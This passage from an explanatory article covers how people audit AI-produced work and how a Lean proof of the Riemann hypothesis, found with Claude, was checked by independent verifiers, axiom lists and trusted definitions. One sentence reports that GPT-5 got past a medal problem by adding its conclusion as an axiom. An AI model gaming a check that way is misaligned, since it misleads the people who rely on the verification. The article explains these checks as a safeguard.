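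Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors regularly select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample of the work. If the people responsible failed to understand a quarter of it, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a roughly 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one example. If they failed to understand only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. This is only a proposal, and the calculation assumes that auditors can reliably tell whether someone understands the work.

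### A proof too long to read

A machine can sometimes check work that nobody has read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) The certification relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

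| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement in Mathlib. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it. |

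Computers can answer every question except the first, which requires people to judge what the mathematics means. Using several checkers matters because a bug in one might make it accept a false proof, but checkers written separately in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms that the proof depends on, which are only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out the trick GPT-5 used in the medal problem, adding the conclusion as an axiom. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports similar checks. An independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on.

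### What people still have to read

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the files contain everything Alpöge set out to prove. One defines four statements, and the other proves them and Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, using theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. To find out what was proved, a person needs to read these two files and the Mathlib definitions they use.

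The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary notation, it is

```
If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

The meaning of this line depends on the definition of ζ. If someone had defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s, the function would never be zero, so the statement would be trivially true and every checker would rightly accept a proof of it. The mistranslated number in Kimina's Lean statement caused the same problem by making a false claim provable.

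Mathlib's definition is much more trustworthy than that. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how its developers added the definition and the formal statement of the hypothesis, and proved well-known facts about the function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, or about 1.645. A function that was always 1 would fail this test. Such theorems help test a definition, although people still have to choose the right ones. The definition and statement were also in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted them to make the proof easier.

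None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Computers had finished checking the proof, but KIberblick reported two days after the release that nobody had yet understood it. By then Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models, that explained part of the argument in conventional mathematics. The guide reduced the hypothesis to 13 other statements but did not fully prove any of them, and it used results from the Lean code to fill some of the gaps.

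On November 25, a version with about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. It is more than 200 times shorter, and reading it at one line per second would take about 21 hours. Understanding it would take much longer, but people can realistically try. The shorter version did not make the theorem more certain in principle, so it is mainly useful to people who want to study, simplify or reuse the argument.

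Most software can't be judged as simply as a proof. A valid proof of the right statement is sufficient however long or ugly it is, but a program that meets its specification may still be too complicated for anyone to change safely. A question such as why sales peaked on certain dates has no formal specification, so someone still has to examine the analysis.
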